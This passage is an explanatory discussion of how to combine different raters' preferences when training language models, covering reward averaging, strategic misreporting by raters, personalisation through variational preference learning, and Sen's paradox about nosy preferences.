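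Training a separate policy for each rater and choosing among them at random gives a different result from averaging the raters' rewards. With the ten raters and beta at 0.1, random choice produces P 65% of the time, R 35%, and Q only 0.5%. Q almost disappears because it is nobody's favourite. Averaging the ten rewards before training gave Q 27%. This is equivalent to multiplying the ten policies together, taking the tenth root and rescaling, so a response needs some support from everyone. Park and colleagues prove a related result for combining people's probability distributions over answers.

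Park and colleagues also show that raters can manipulate rules for combining preferences by misreporting what they want. Suppose one rater would like the model to give the first of two answers 60% of the time, while all the others would like 20%. A version of the minimum rule produces the first answer a third of the time. If the first rater claims to want 87%, the rate rises to exactly the 60% they wanted. Park and colleagues propose charging each rater for the effect of their report on the others, which would be hard to do with ordinary users.

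An ensemble that shows several answers, or picks among its policies, still needs weights, so the result depends on who the raters are or how the developer defined the groups. Writing a consensus statement still requires choosing between the mean, the product and the minimum.

Personalisation gives each user the response that user prefers. Rater 1 gets R, raters 7 to 10 get P, and raters 2 to 6 get either. All ten ratings are now 1, so the result does well under every welfare rule. If people care only about their own answers and the developer knows what they want, this is clearly better than any single policy.

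Learning what each user wants takes data. Park and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of the five most active raters in a summarisation dataset, with 5,373 comparisons from each. With Llama 3 8B, models fitted to each rater or to two clusters of raters predicted new choices significantly better than one pooled model. Most users will never provide thousands of comparisons, so Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a network to infer a user's preferences from a few choices, and pass that estimate to a shared reward model and policy. Their paper, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, reports gains of 10% to 25% over earlier methods in predicting rewards on language tasks.

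The problem of units remains even here. Poddar and colleagues found that the scales of the learned rewards could vary widely between users, which gives users with larger numbers more influence when one policy is trained to serve everyone. The researchers keep each user's rewards within similar bounds. This improves training, but it also amounts to deciding that everyone's range should count about equally. Because data and computing power are limited, developers must also decide whose preferences the model should learn best, and a user with no history gets a default policy that the developer has chosen for everyone.

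Personalisation also can't settle preferences about what other people receive. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, calls these preferences nosy, and its examples include not wanting others to see instructions for building a bomb. Giving P only to the other nine raters solves the problem if P harmed rater 1 in particular. But rater 1 may have called P harmful because its advice would endanger anyone who followed it, and would then still object to the others seeing it.

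Letting everyone decide about their own answers can produce a result that everyone likes less than some alternative. The chapter illustrates this with Sen's paradox about two people, Prude and Lewd, and a controversial book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each controls their own reading, Prude declines and Lewd reads the book, although both would have preferred Prude to read it.

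A developer can ignore nosy preferences about tone or length without much trouble. For dangerous instructions or private information about third parties, somebody has to set limits that apply to every user, including those who would rate the forbidden answer "helpful, harmless". Halpern and colleagues also mention calls to limit how far models adapt to each user's existing views, because such adaptation may narrow the information people see. People will disagree about where to set these limits, and a personalised model can't give each person a different one.
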